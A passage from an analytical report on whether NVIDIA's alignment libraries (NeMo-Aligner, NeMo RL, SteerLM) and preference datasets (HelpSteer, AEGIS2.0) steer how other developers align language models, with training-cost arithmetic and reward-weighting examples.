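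Most of this evidence concerns chips and does not transfer directly to alignment. Two companies can depend entirely on CUDA and train their models to treat the locked-out tenant in opposite ways. Developers usually write methods such as DPO in PyTorch, a programming framework created by Meta that also runs on other companies' accelerators. A South Korean assessment of dependence on foreign technology, reported by Digital Today, drew the same distinction. It described CUDA and NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs as an absolute monopoly, but judged that PyTorch effectively dominates AI development platforms.

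The American question about Hugging Face is more relevant, because it concerns what developers find when they look for a model or a dataset. NVIDIA is the site's largest contributor of open models and data, according to Huang, but its roughly 500 models are only about one in 6,000 of those on the site. As an ordinary contributor, NVIDIA can't do much to get them noticed, but the site's owner could, for instance by changing which models appear first in a search. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an investor, Michael Monaghan, who thinks the site's neutrality also keeps developers on it, so heavy-handed promotion could backfire.

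A separate article by Digital Today comes closest to applying the whole steering argument to NVIDIA's free releases. It argues that the free models, data and framework run most efficiently on NVIDIA's own GPUs, and that NVIDIA's coalition of partners looks like a step towards de facto standards, meaning practices that most of an industry follows although no law requires them. Its technical examples are the internal design of Nemotron 3, which assumes NVIDIA's system for linking 72 GPUs, and training in a number format that matches Blackwell chips. These features tie a model to NVIDIA hardware, but a company can use a preference dataset such as HelpSteer3 just as well on Google's chips, so any influence the data has would come from the judgements it contains.

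### Where the techniques came from

Chip makers did not invent most alignment practices, which suggests that they may not set the field's direction.

RLHF in its modern form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which they preferred. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. Anthropic used RLHF the same year to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and published its comparisons for others to use.

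In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training models with written principles. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then learns to imitate the rewrites. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements in training for harmlessness. A developer can then change the rules by editing a document instead of instructing a new group of labellers.

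DPO came from Stanford in May 2023 and owes more to algebra than to equipment. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the RLHF objective has a best solution with a known form. Rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the trained model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ takes far too much compute to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels out, leaving the DPO loss.

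DeepSeek published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and the method became famous when the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Lambert's textbook has separate headings for three complete recipes (InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1), none of which came from a company that sold chips at the time.

The claim that chip makers follow the field fits NVIDIA much better than it fits Google. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, has used its own accelerators since 2015. By this report's definition, a chip maker therefore helped to invent modern RLHF. But DeepMind did so as a research laboratory, and its work on human preferences had no obvious connection with selling chips.

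NVIDIA tried to introduce its own method, SteerLM, which it published in October 2023, five months after DPO. Labellers score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and length, and the model learns to write answers that match any set of scores, so a user can ask for the highest helpfulness score. NVIDIA included SteerLM in its free alignment software and built the first HelpSteer dataset to go with it. DPO had no chip maker behind it, but it is now a standard method with its own section in Lambert's textbook, while SteerLM isn't in the table of contents. The dataset lasted better than the method because developers could use its ratings to train ordinary reward models.

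This is the most direct evidence against strong steering, though it is a single case and DPO may simply have been the better idea. Developers' limited use of sparsity is also evidence against strong steering, since good hardware support evidently wasn't enough to make sparsity popular.

Some writers also argue that research shapes hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can direct the design of chips. It advises them to create a market for new hardware by writing algorithms for it before it is widely available. Hooker had already conceded part of this, writing that hardware was in many ways catching up with research and that she expected designers to support compression techniques that GPUs then handled badly. NVIDIA also uses Nemotron to learn what its chips should do, which sounds more like following the field than leading it. Catanzaro told Interconnects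 that the team learns from what others do.

The largest developers can write their own software, which further protects them from a vendor's preferences. Google trains Gemini on its own chips. DeepSeek used NVIDIA's GPUs but built its own training framework. OpenAI and Anthropic were using RLHF before NVIDIA offered a library for it, though it is hard to say how much vendor code they use now.

Competition between models may also limit what a chip maker can impose. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that a model stays among the best for its price for only a few months. A developer who adopted a poor method because it came with the chips would soon fall behind. This argument is strong for mistakes that customers notice, such as bad code, but weaker for alignment, because a model that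 refuses a few too many legitimate questions, or answers a few too many dangerous ones, might lose no customers.

### How a follower can still steer

The history of the techniques shows who invented them, but an ordinary company only needs to choose among existing ones. An insurer that wants a model to draft letters about claims could use SFT alone, add DPO, or build a reward model and use GRPO. If its engineers read a chip maker's guide whose worked example uses SFT followed by GRPO, they will probably try that first, and if the letters are good, they may never try the others.

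Early choices can reinforce themselves. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends Hooker's argument to the tests that researchers use. It points out that a method with a good reputation attracts more follow-up work and tuning, and therefore gets better results. If fewer people had kept tuning DPO's learning rate, for example, researchers might have concluded that DPO didn't work.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a vendor's examples might count. Assume that methods A and B are equally good. Each new team copies one working example at random from those already published, and then publishes its own. If there are $a$ examples of A and $b$ of B at the start, the expected share of A in the long run is

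$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With three examples of A and one of B, A's expected share is 75%, and its chance of ending up with a lasting majority is 87.5%. If ten examples of each method already exist when the vendor adds its three and one, A's expected share is only 13/24, or 54%, and its chance of a lasting majority falls to about 66%. Real teams don't choose at random, and they abandon methods that fail, but the model still suggests that a vendor has much more influence when it arrives early.

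By that reasoning, NVIDIA had only modest influence over the choice between DPO and older forms of RLHF, because other free libraries and many published examples already existed. It may have more influence where practice is less settled, such as in risk tests for companies that deploy models.

A company that follows quickly also gains some power to steer. As Lambert pointed out, research on CUDA puts NVIDIA "so many steps closer" to new methods. Owning Hugging Face would bring it closer still. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst quoted by Axios, expects the purchase to show NVIDIA which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press reports it. NVIDIA could then package a promising method while only a few examples of it existed. The company would still be following the researchers who invented the method, but thousands of other companies might first encounter the method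 in NVIDIA's version, with NVIDIA's settings.

### Five questions that would separate the readings

The two readings lead to different expectations on five points. Some points may favour one reading and some the other, since a chip maker might have little effect on the choice of technique but a large effect on the data.

| Question | What would count for steering | What would count for following |
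|---|---|---|
| Do training libraries decide which technique developers use? | Teams with similar tasks choose different methods depending on their library, and change method when the library's examples change. | A method becomes popular before chip makers support it, and teams change library to get the method they want. |
| Do chip makers' datasets carry their judgements into other companies' models? | Models trained on the data copy its particular line on borderline requests, and developers leave that line alone. | Developers filter or relabel the data, or its judgements match those already common elsewhere. |
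| How hard is it to leave one chip maker's tools? | Moving an alignment recipe to other chips takes months or gives worse models, so teams stay or drop parts of the recipe. | The same recipe works on other chips after small changes. |
| What did vendor-supplied tools do to earlier computing markets? | Developers kept using a vendor's tools, and building what those tools made easy, long after better ones appeared. | Developers moved to better or more neutral tools soon after they appeared. |
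| Do chip makers' risk tests become safety standards? | Buyers, auditors or regulators adopt a chip maker's tests before independent bodies have settled on their own. | The tests repeat what independent bodies had already agreed, or few organisations outside the chip maker's customers use them. |

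## Does a training library decide which technique is used?

A training library never strictly decides which technique a team uses, because a capable team can program any published technique itself, but it does change how much work each one takes. If one technique takes an afternoon to try and another takes two months to build, a small team with a deadline will probably never learn whether the second would have given it a better model.

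A training library can help more with the older form of RLHF, which relies on an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), than with DPO. DPO adds one formula to a program that already does SFT. PPO is much harder to build, because the program has to pass text and scores between four large models while training two of them.

### What a library saves its users

A training library saves teams from writing their own code, but its tested settings may be worth more. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a free library whose developers include engineers at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. The paper lists eleven adjustments that keep PPO stable. For example, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, and in the paper's test it had a learning rate 18 times that of the main model. A team that missed a few of these adjustments might decide that PPO doesn't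 work.

Published example runs leave users even fewer choices to make. When NVIDIA introduced NeMo RL in 2025, it showed how to reproduce DeepScaleR, a recipe developed outside the company that uses GRPO to train a small model on hard mathematics problems. The user installs the library and runs three commands, each letting the model work with longer texts than the last. The configuration files already name the dataset and fix the settings. NVIDIA also published the training curve from its own run, so users whose scores lag behind it know something has gone wrong.

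The examples also come with data. As of May 2026, NVIDIA's standard GRPO example trained a model on mathematics, while its DPO and reward model examples both used HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's own preference dataset. Each example could be started on a single GPU with one command. An engineer who ran the DPO example unchanged, just to see how DPO works, would have trained a model on the opinions of NVIDIA's annotators. The library may do more to spread HelpSteer3 than to spread DPO, which is widely available elsewhere.

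Software can also affect a technique's reputation. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit called AlignTune on top of two free libraries, Hugging Face's TRL and Unsloth, which is designed for speed. Unsloth alters code that other libraries share, so two runs with identical settings can train differently depending on which library the program loads first. A researcher comparing two techniques may therefore credit one of them for results that come from its better code.

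### NeMo-Aligner and the price of PPO

NVIDIA's main alignment library before NeMo RL was NeMo-Aligner. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its support for SFT, PPO, DPO, SteerLM and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own earlier attempts. They thought existing free tools, such as TRL and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, were good starting points, but wanted one that could handle the largest open models.

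PPO needed the most engineering. NeMo-Aligner divides PPO's four models between two groups of GPUs. One group trains the main model and runs the frozen policy. These two models have the same structure, so the library keeps the frozen policy's weights in CPU memory and swaps them in when needed. The other group trains the value model and runs the reward model in the same way. The groups can work at the same time, and the developers chose their sizes to keep both busy.

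Even so, most of the time goes on writing answers. In a test with two 70-billion-parameter models on 96 GPUs, one PPO training step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds for the main model to write answers. When Shen and colleagues removed TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for fast text generation, the step took 372.2 seconds, almost seven times as long. At that speed, a run of 1,000 steps would take about 103 hours instead of 15, and at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour it would cost about $29,800 instead of $4,300. DPO gains nothing from fast generation because it trains on stored answers, so TensorRT-LLM can determine whether PPO looks affordable compared with DPO.

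The sevenfold difference overstates NVIDIA's contribution, since the slow alternative in that test was NVIDIA's own basic code. Outsiders already had vLLM, a free program for fast text generation. Hu and colleagues combined it with a different way of spreading the four models over the chips. Their library processed 1,024 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model in 4,489 seconds, while a version of DeepSpeed-Chat they had tuned themselves took 10,407. PPO would have become faster even without NeMo-Aligner, though perhaps not for the largest models.

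The library scaled well at those sizes. Going from 192 GPUs to 768 made each step 3.35 times faster, compared with four times for perfect scaling, so each step used about 19% more GPU time. Shen and colleagues also ran PPO on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 1,008 GPUs, a number that few outside developers could have used.

The paper reports less about whether PPO was worth the effort. PPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 7.96 to 8.13. The paper elsewhere treats a difference of 0.11 on that test as noise.

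### How software changes the memory bill

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2,520 gigabytes of memory with PPO, 1,400 with GRPO and 1,260 with DPO if everything stays on the GPUs, but a library can move some of the data elsewhere.

Of the 16 bytes for each parameter of a model in training, two hold the parameter itself and two hold its gradient, which indicates which way to adjust it. The other twelve belong to the optimizer, the part of the training program that makes the adjustments, and hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, at four bytes each. The optimizer needs these twelve bytes only when it updates the model, so a library can move them to the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower to reach. Each model in training then takes up $70 \times 4 = 280$ gigabytes on the GPUs instead of 1,120. A frozen model takes up 140, and the library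 can move that out too when it isn't in use.

The table shows GPU memory in gigabytes, with the number of 80-gigabyte chips in brackets. It leaves out memory for activations, the intermediate results a model produces as it processes text.

| Technique | Models in training / frozen | Everything on the GPUs | Optimizer data moved out | Frozen models moved out as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | 2 / 2 | 2,520 (32) | 840 (11) | 560 (7) |
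| GRPO with a reward model | 1 / 2 | 1,400 (18) | 560 (7) | 280 (4) |
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 1,260 (16) | 420 (6) | 280 (4) |

PPO still needs about twice as much memory as DPO, but the difference shrinks from sixteen chips to three. In theory, a laboratory with one eight-GPU machine could fit the models for either technique.

OpenRLHF's published settings for PPO at this size are close to that estimate. They use 16 A100 chips. Four hold the main model and its frozen copy, four hold the value and reward models, and eight only generate answers. Each group of four has 320 gigabytes if the chips are the 80-gigabyte version, compared with the estimated 280 it needs.

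A library can also widen the gap between the number of chips DPO and PPO need. If it moved data out of chip memory for DPO but not for PPO, its users would need 4 chips for DPO and 32 for PPO. Something similar happened in 2024, when, according to Hu and colleagues, TRL offered DPO but couldn't run full PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues were promoting a competing library, and TRL has changed since. But at the time, a TRL user with a large model had a strong reason to choose DPO that was unrelated to how well either technique aligned models.

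The arithmetic gives a minimum, and real runs can need many more chips. SteerLM, NVIDIA's alternative to RLHF, trains one model at a time and holds no frozen copy, so it should fit on 14 chips, but Shen and colleagues needed at least 32. They cut this to 8 with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, in this case 89 million instead of 70 billion. The score on MT-Bench hardly changed. The reduction of 24 chips is larger than the difference between PPO and DPO in the table.

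### What NVIDIA added and dropped

NVIDIA stopped maintaining NeMo-Aligner on 15 May 2025 and told users to move to NeMo RL. It archived the old code that November. Readers can compare what the two libraries offer using NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* documentation, from that library's later period, and its *NeMo RL Documentation*, from October 2026.

| Technique | NeMo-Aligner | NeMo RL, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
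| SFT, reward models, DPO | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | Yes, but missing from the list of algorithms in May 2026 |
| GRPO and its relatives DAPO and CISPO | Not listed | Yes |
| Learning from a teacher model | During SFT | On the student's own answers, with one teacher or several |
| SteerLM and SteerLM 2.0 | Yes | Not listed |
| SPIN | Yes | Not listed |
| Rejection sampling (SFT on the model's best-scoring answers) | Yes | Not listed |
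| Constitutional AI | Full worked example | Not listed |

Users can still add a technique that NVIDIA doesn't list, but they have to write and test it themselves.

Most of the additions suit tasks with checkable answers. DAPO, for example, fixes a problem in GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt, so DAPO skips it. ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO in March 2025, and NVIDIA added it to its library that October. In NVIDIA's guide for its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the step after RLVR is to train several specialist teacher models. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' word choices.

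The biggest loss for alignment is the worked example of Constitutional AI. NVIDIA's old documentation walked users through every step of Anthropic's method with a small Mistral model, ending with PPO. NeMo RL contains most of the same parts, but developers now have to know that the method exists and how to assemble it.

Some of the safety work has moved to NeMo Gym, the companion library of practice environments. An environment consists of a set of tasks, a way for the model to act on them, a record of what has happened so far and a program that scores the result. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* page from June 2026 lists three safety environments, which cover ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, resisting attempts to get around a model's rules, and excessive refusals. More than twenty entries cover mathematics, and a few of those link to a public dataset. The safety environments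 don't link to one, so training a model on mathematics is still easier for outsiders, who get only five example tasks with each safety environment and may have to find or generate the rest.

Environments also contain decisions that look technical. One environment teaches models to admit when they don't know an answer, by giving different scores to correct answers, admissions of ignorance and wrong answers. If those scores were 1, 0.4 and 0, a model would do best by guessing whenever it had more than a 40% chance of being right. If the middle score were 0.8, it would do best by guessing only above 80%. A hospital would presumably want the higher threshold, but it might never notice that somebody had chosen one.

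Developers can use these environments without NVIDIA's training library, NeMo RL. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* page lists verl, which began at ByteDance, and Unsloth as alternatives, and NVIDIA's table of compatible libraries also includes TRL. NVIDIA may influence the tasks and scores that developers use even where it doesn't influence their choice of algorithm.

### SteerLM, a technique with a chip maker behind it

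SteerLM is a good test of whether NVIDIA can make a technique popular, because NVIDIA invented it and gave it nearly every advantage a library can offer. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SteerLM* that RLHF was too complicated for most developers and reduced people's many preferences to a single score.

Their alternative begins with a model that learns to rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. This model then rates the answers in other datasets, which also smooths out differences between strict and lenient human raters. Next comes a modified form of SFT. Ordinary SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y|x)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. SteerLM adds the ratings $v$ to the prompt and minimises

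$$-\log \pi(y \mid x, v)$$

The model therefore learns what good and bad answers look like, and which labels belong to each. In the last step, it writes new answers to requests for the highest quality. The rating model replaces the requested score with its own score for each answer, and a second round of SFT uses these corrected labels. An adviser to locked-out tenants could then ask for maximum helpfulness and no humour, while a games company could ask the same model for a rude villain.

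SteerLM requires the model to write only one batch of answers during training, before the last round, so it avoids the slowest part of PPO. Dong and colleagues called it "much easier to train", and NVIDIA told developers that they could get reasonable results with little tuning. NVIDIA released the code and a trained model, and *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 70B, which outsiders could download.

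The original evidence for SteerLM was weaker than it looked. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts, and a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model got 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF got 94.2%. But the two models differed in size and starting model. The same LLaMA model with SFT alone got 93.2%, so RLHF added only one point. Guanaco, a larger model that also used only SFT, got 102.4%. The starting model and the data could easily explain more of SteerLM's lead than the technique.

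NVIDIA's own developers never relied exclusively on SteerLM. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HelpSteer2* that the in-house models that produced answers for the dataset had been variously trained with SFT, SteerLM, RLHF and DPO. They also proposed SteerLM 2.0, which adds repeated rounds of training to make answers match the requested ratings more closely. SteerLM's rating model proved more useful than the rest of the technique. A version with 340 billion parameters came first on RewardBench, a test of reward models, in June 2024. Wang and colleagues thought separate scores helped, because a model that has to rate length on its own is less likely to mistake a long answer for a good one. When Shen and colleagues demonstrated PPO, the technique SteerLM was meant to replace, in NeMo-Aligner, they released a SteerLM reward model with the result.

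People outside NVIDIA read about SteerLM, but few seem to have trained models with it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared its own method with SteerLM and found that SteerLM's answers strayed very far from those of the SFT model. That result may not apply to NVIDIA's version, because the researchers wrote their own and used GPT-3.5 to rate the answers. *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* (2024) credits SteerLM as an inspiration for a different method. *Steerable by Design* (2026) shares SteerLM's goal of letting users adjust a model, and pursues it by turning a one-sentence description of the desired behaviour into settings inside the model.

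All three papers would look much the same in a citation count, but none shows a developer choosing SteerLM to align a product. Recent training recipes are better evidence of which techniques developers use. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3 in 2025, and Ai2's Olmo 3 went from SFT to DPO to RLVR. Seven of the ten methods in AlignTune's 2026 list are GRPO or related methods, and the list doesn't include SteerLM.

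### Which libraries developers use

SteerLM's failure would be stronger evidence against steering if many people had used NeMo-Aligner. The *nemo-aligner* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows 211 downloads in one month from PyPI, the standard site for Python packages. That figure dates from around August 2025, after NVIDIA had told people to leave the library, and it excludes anyone who got the library inside NVIDIA's ready-made software containers. But the page also lists 59 issues (public bug reports and questions), and NVIDIA employees wrote at least 44 of them. No other package on PyPI depended on the library.

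GitHub stars and download counts don't show which technique people used. A star is a bookmark on GitHub, where programmers share code. It takes one click and usually stays in place after the person loses interest or the project closes. A star from a company that trains a model for millions of users counts the same as one from a student who liked the description. NeMo-Aligner had 837 stars, and NeMo RL had about 2,000 by August 2026, which shows that more people had heard of NeMo RL. Automated testing systems can inflate download counts by fetching the same package hundreds of times a day. A download of TRL also looks the same whether the user wants SFT, DPO or GRPO.

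The projects developers build on each library are better evidence, though patchy. Lyngkhoi and colleagues built their toolkit on TRL and Unsloth and didn't include NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has written guides for using NeMo Gym with Unsloth and verl, and an earlier version pointed to an example for OpenRLHF, which suggests that the company expected to find many potential users among people using those libraries. DeepSpeed-Chat was a leading rival in both 2024 library papers, but NVIDIA doesn't name it among those integrations. Among model developers, the Motif 3 team cites NeMo RL, while Ai2 and DeepSeek have used their own training software.

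NVIDIA also seems to have learned from its rivals. Hu and colleagues had complained in 2024 that Megatron, the NVIDIA software underneath NeMo-Aligner, didn't work with Hugging Face's popular model library, so each new model required extensive changes to the code. They built OpenRLHF to work with Hugging Face models, and used vLLM to write answers and a program called Ray to coordinate the chips. NeMo RL launched with all three, leaving NVIDIA's own alternative to vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, as a possible later addition. Other libraries had made similar choices, so NVIDIA may not have copied OpenRLHF in particular, but it was clearly moving towards tools that developers already used.

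The evidence suggests that NVIDIA's libraries follow developers' choice of technique rather than decide it. GRPO became famous before NeMo RL supported it, NVIDIA's library added DAPO seven months after publication, and SteerLM didn't catch on despite years of support. Other libraries may still influence the choice. TRL's limits in 2024 probably did push some people with large models towards DPO. NVIDIA will own TRL if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, and a technique it favoured would then reach far more developers than SteerLM did.

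### A study that could settle it

An experiment could directly measure how a guide's worked example affects which technique engineers use. Researchers would give engineers the same base model, task and computing budget, and a library that supports SFT, DPO and GRPO equally well. A random half of the engineers would get a guide whose worked example uses DPO, and the other half a guide whose example uses GRPO. The researchers would record which technique each engineer used for the final model, and test how the models handled borderline requests.

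This wouldn't need many people. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares choosing GRPO in the two groups, the usual formula for the number of engineers in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The researchers would need about 90 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. The engineers would also need enough time and computing power to try a second technique, or nearly all of them would stick with the example.

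Past changes to the libraries offer an easier test. PPO was missing from NeMo RL's list of algorithms in May 2026 and appeared later that year. Researchers could follow teams that were already using NeMo RL and compare them with teams that used TRL or verl throughout. If the share using PPO rose from 5% to 15% in the first group and from 5% to 7% in the second, the library's change would account for about eight percentage points, provided PPO use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers would need to follow the same teams over time, because a simple count of NeMo RL users would also include teams that already wanted PPO and switched to NeMo RL once it was available there.

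## What counts as helpful or harmful in chip makers' datasets?

Running NVIDIA's DPO example unchanged trains a model on the annotators' opinions in HelpSteer3. NVIDIA has published its instructions to the annotators, so outsiders can see which opinions it asked for and, in some cases, what a model learned from them.

### The annotators and their instructions

HelpSteer2, from June 2024, contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. About 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because the annotators weren't expected to understand them.

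Some of the judgements depend on small differences between responses. In one example from the instructions, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using only American annotators may also have made the data less useful to developers elsewhere.

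NVIDIA recruited far more widely for the next version. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They rated each of two answers on the same five qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The data covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part.

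| Part of HelpSteer3 | Comparisons | Extra requirement | Most common locations of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work as a software engineer | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

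Although the annotators came from 77 countries, three English-speaking countries supplied 85% of those who worked on general questions, the largest part of the dataset. These questions include most of the requests where taste and manners matter.

The instructions put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally affect the verdict only when two answers are otherwise tied, and annotators who can't choose between them should slightly prefer the shorter one. For code, NVIDIA also asked whether the program had enough explanatory comments and followed an established style.

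That last instruction had a visible effect. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored only 65.5% and 54.8% on the coding questions in two standard tests, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the tests check only whether the program works. A company that has to maintain its software for ten years might agree with NVIDIA's annotators, but a developer who wants a model to win programming contests would probably do better with other data.

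NVIDIA also had to decide how to handle disagreement between annotators. Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. NVIDIA would keep the first three ratings, so the dataset would record that the first answer is better, although two of the five people preferred the second.

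Filtering out disagreement removes careless mistakes, but also honest minority views. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 (1 is perfect agreement), partly because of this filtering and partly because NVIDIA clarified the instructions. A reward model trained on the remaining annotations will reflect more consensus on some questions than the annotators had.

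### The requests NVIDIA left out

NVIDIA filtered out prompts and answers that looked unsafe from HelpSteer3, and annotators had to skip any it had missed. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The user's intentions made no difference. One example in the instructions is a novelist who wants to know how a hero could build a makeshift bomb to escape from prison.

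An annotator who suspected the locked-out tenant of planning a burglary would have skipped that question too. HelpSteer3 therefore contains little about the borderline requests that developers are most likely to disagree about. The remaining data probably favours answering over refusing, because annotators could mark an "unwarranted refusal" as a fault but saw few requests that a model ought to refuse.

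Even so, reward models trained on HelpSteer3 do well on safety questions. Wang and colleagues trained their models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. These models scored between 88.0% and 94.5% on the safety part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, depending on which parts of HelpSteer3 they were trained on. Models trained from the same starting point on three other datasets scored between 93.8% and 94.8%. The narrow range suggests that most of the models' safety judgement came from Meta's earlier training. A team that trained Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same data would probably get a reward model that reflects more of Alibaba's view of what is dangerous.

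### How ratings become a score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should be preferred 88% of the time. The version NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3 gives more weight to pairs with a strong preference, so the habits of the companies that hired the annotators have some influence. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual part, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

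The HelpSteer2 reward models instead predict the five ratings, then combine them using fixed weights. The table applies NVIDIA's published weights for its 70-billion-parameter reward model to two invented answers to the locked-out tenant. Answer A briefly recommends calling the landlord and a locksmith. Answer B adds what to do if neither picks up the phone, but is much longer.

| Quality | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
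|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 4 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total with all five weights** | | **6.30** | **6.15** |
| **Total without the last two** | | **6.15** | **6.80** |

With all five weights, A scores higher because B loses 1.20 points for verbosity and A loses only 0.40. Without the weight on verbosity, B scores higher. Only the order of the two answers is meaningful, because HelpSteer2's totals aren't calibrated to give the probability that one answer is preferred. If the totals were Bradley-Terry scores, A's lead of 0.15 would give it a 54% chance of being preferred.

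NVIDIA found the weights by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench. When it used the same reward model to train assistants, it dropped the weights for complexity and verbosity, so B would have scored higher than A. Wang and colleagues also published different weights for their 340-billion-parameter reward model, including 0.30 for helpfulness and −0.33 for verbosity. If B's verbosity rating were 2 instead of 3, B would score 0.25 points higher than A with the smaller model's weights, but 0.03 points lower with the larger model's. A developer who downloaded one of these reward models would be choosing how to score long answers, probably without knowing it.

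Most pairs are less evenly matched than this one. Using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the larger model's RewardBench score by only one percentage point. The weights matter mainly when two answers are about equally correct, which is common for questions about tone or how much detail to give.

### How good the reward models are

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and reported top scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best earlier reward models had scored about 70% and 64%. The two top scores came from different models, the first trained only on the multilingual comparisons and the second only on the general, scientific and code comparisons. A model trained on all the comparisons scored 78.5% and 68.9%, below the top score on each test.

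The two models differ most in how they treat length. When both answers were short, both models chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the correct answer was short and the incorrect one was long, the multilingual model still chose correctly 78% of the time, but the English model did so only 60% of the time. The English model learned to favour longer answers even though NVIDIA had told annotators to prefer the shorter of two equal ones, so reading the instructions is not enough to know what a reward model will reward.

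Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct nevertheless improved more when Wang and colleagues trained it with the English model. Its Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 when they used the multilingual model. The comparison isn't clean, because the English run used many more prompts and five times as much computing. An AI judge also assigns the Arena Hard scores, and it may favor detailed responses, as the English model does.

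Later models have beaten both records. In the same paper, NVIDIA trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. By averaging 32 attempts, these models reached 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench, though even a single judgement takes over a hundred times as much computing as one from an ordinary reward model. In February 2026, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reported a new state of the art across the two tests for a 30-billion-parameter model, and in October *Judging the Justification* (2026) reported that a model with only 8 billion parameters had beaten strong rivals. Both used data from HelpSteer3, so the dataset has remained useful after NVIDIA's own reward models lost their lead.

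### What counts as harm

NVIDIA deals with harmful requests in a separate family of datasets. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, describe 34,248 examples of what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots might reply. NVIDIA now calls the data Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. It has twelve main categories of harm:

- violence, threats, harassment and hate
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
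- suicide and self-harm
- illegal weapons, controlled drugs and criminal planning
- breaches of privacy
- profanity

Annotators could also choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. NVIDIA turned these descriptions into nine narrower categories, such as malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice.

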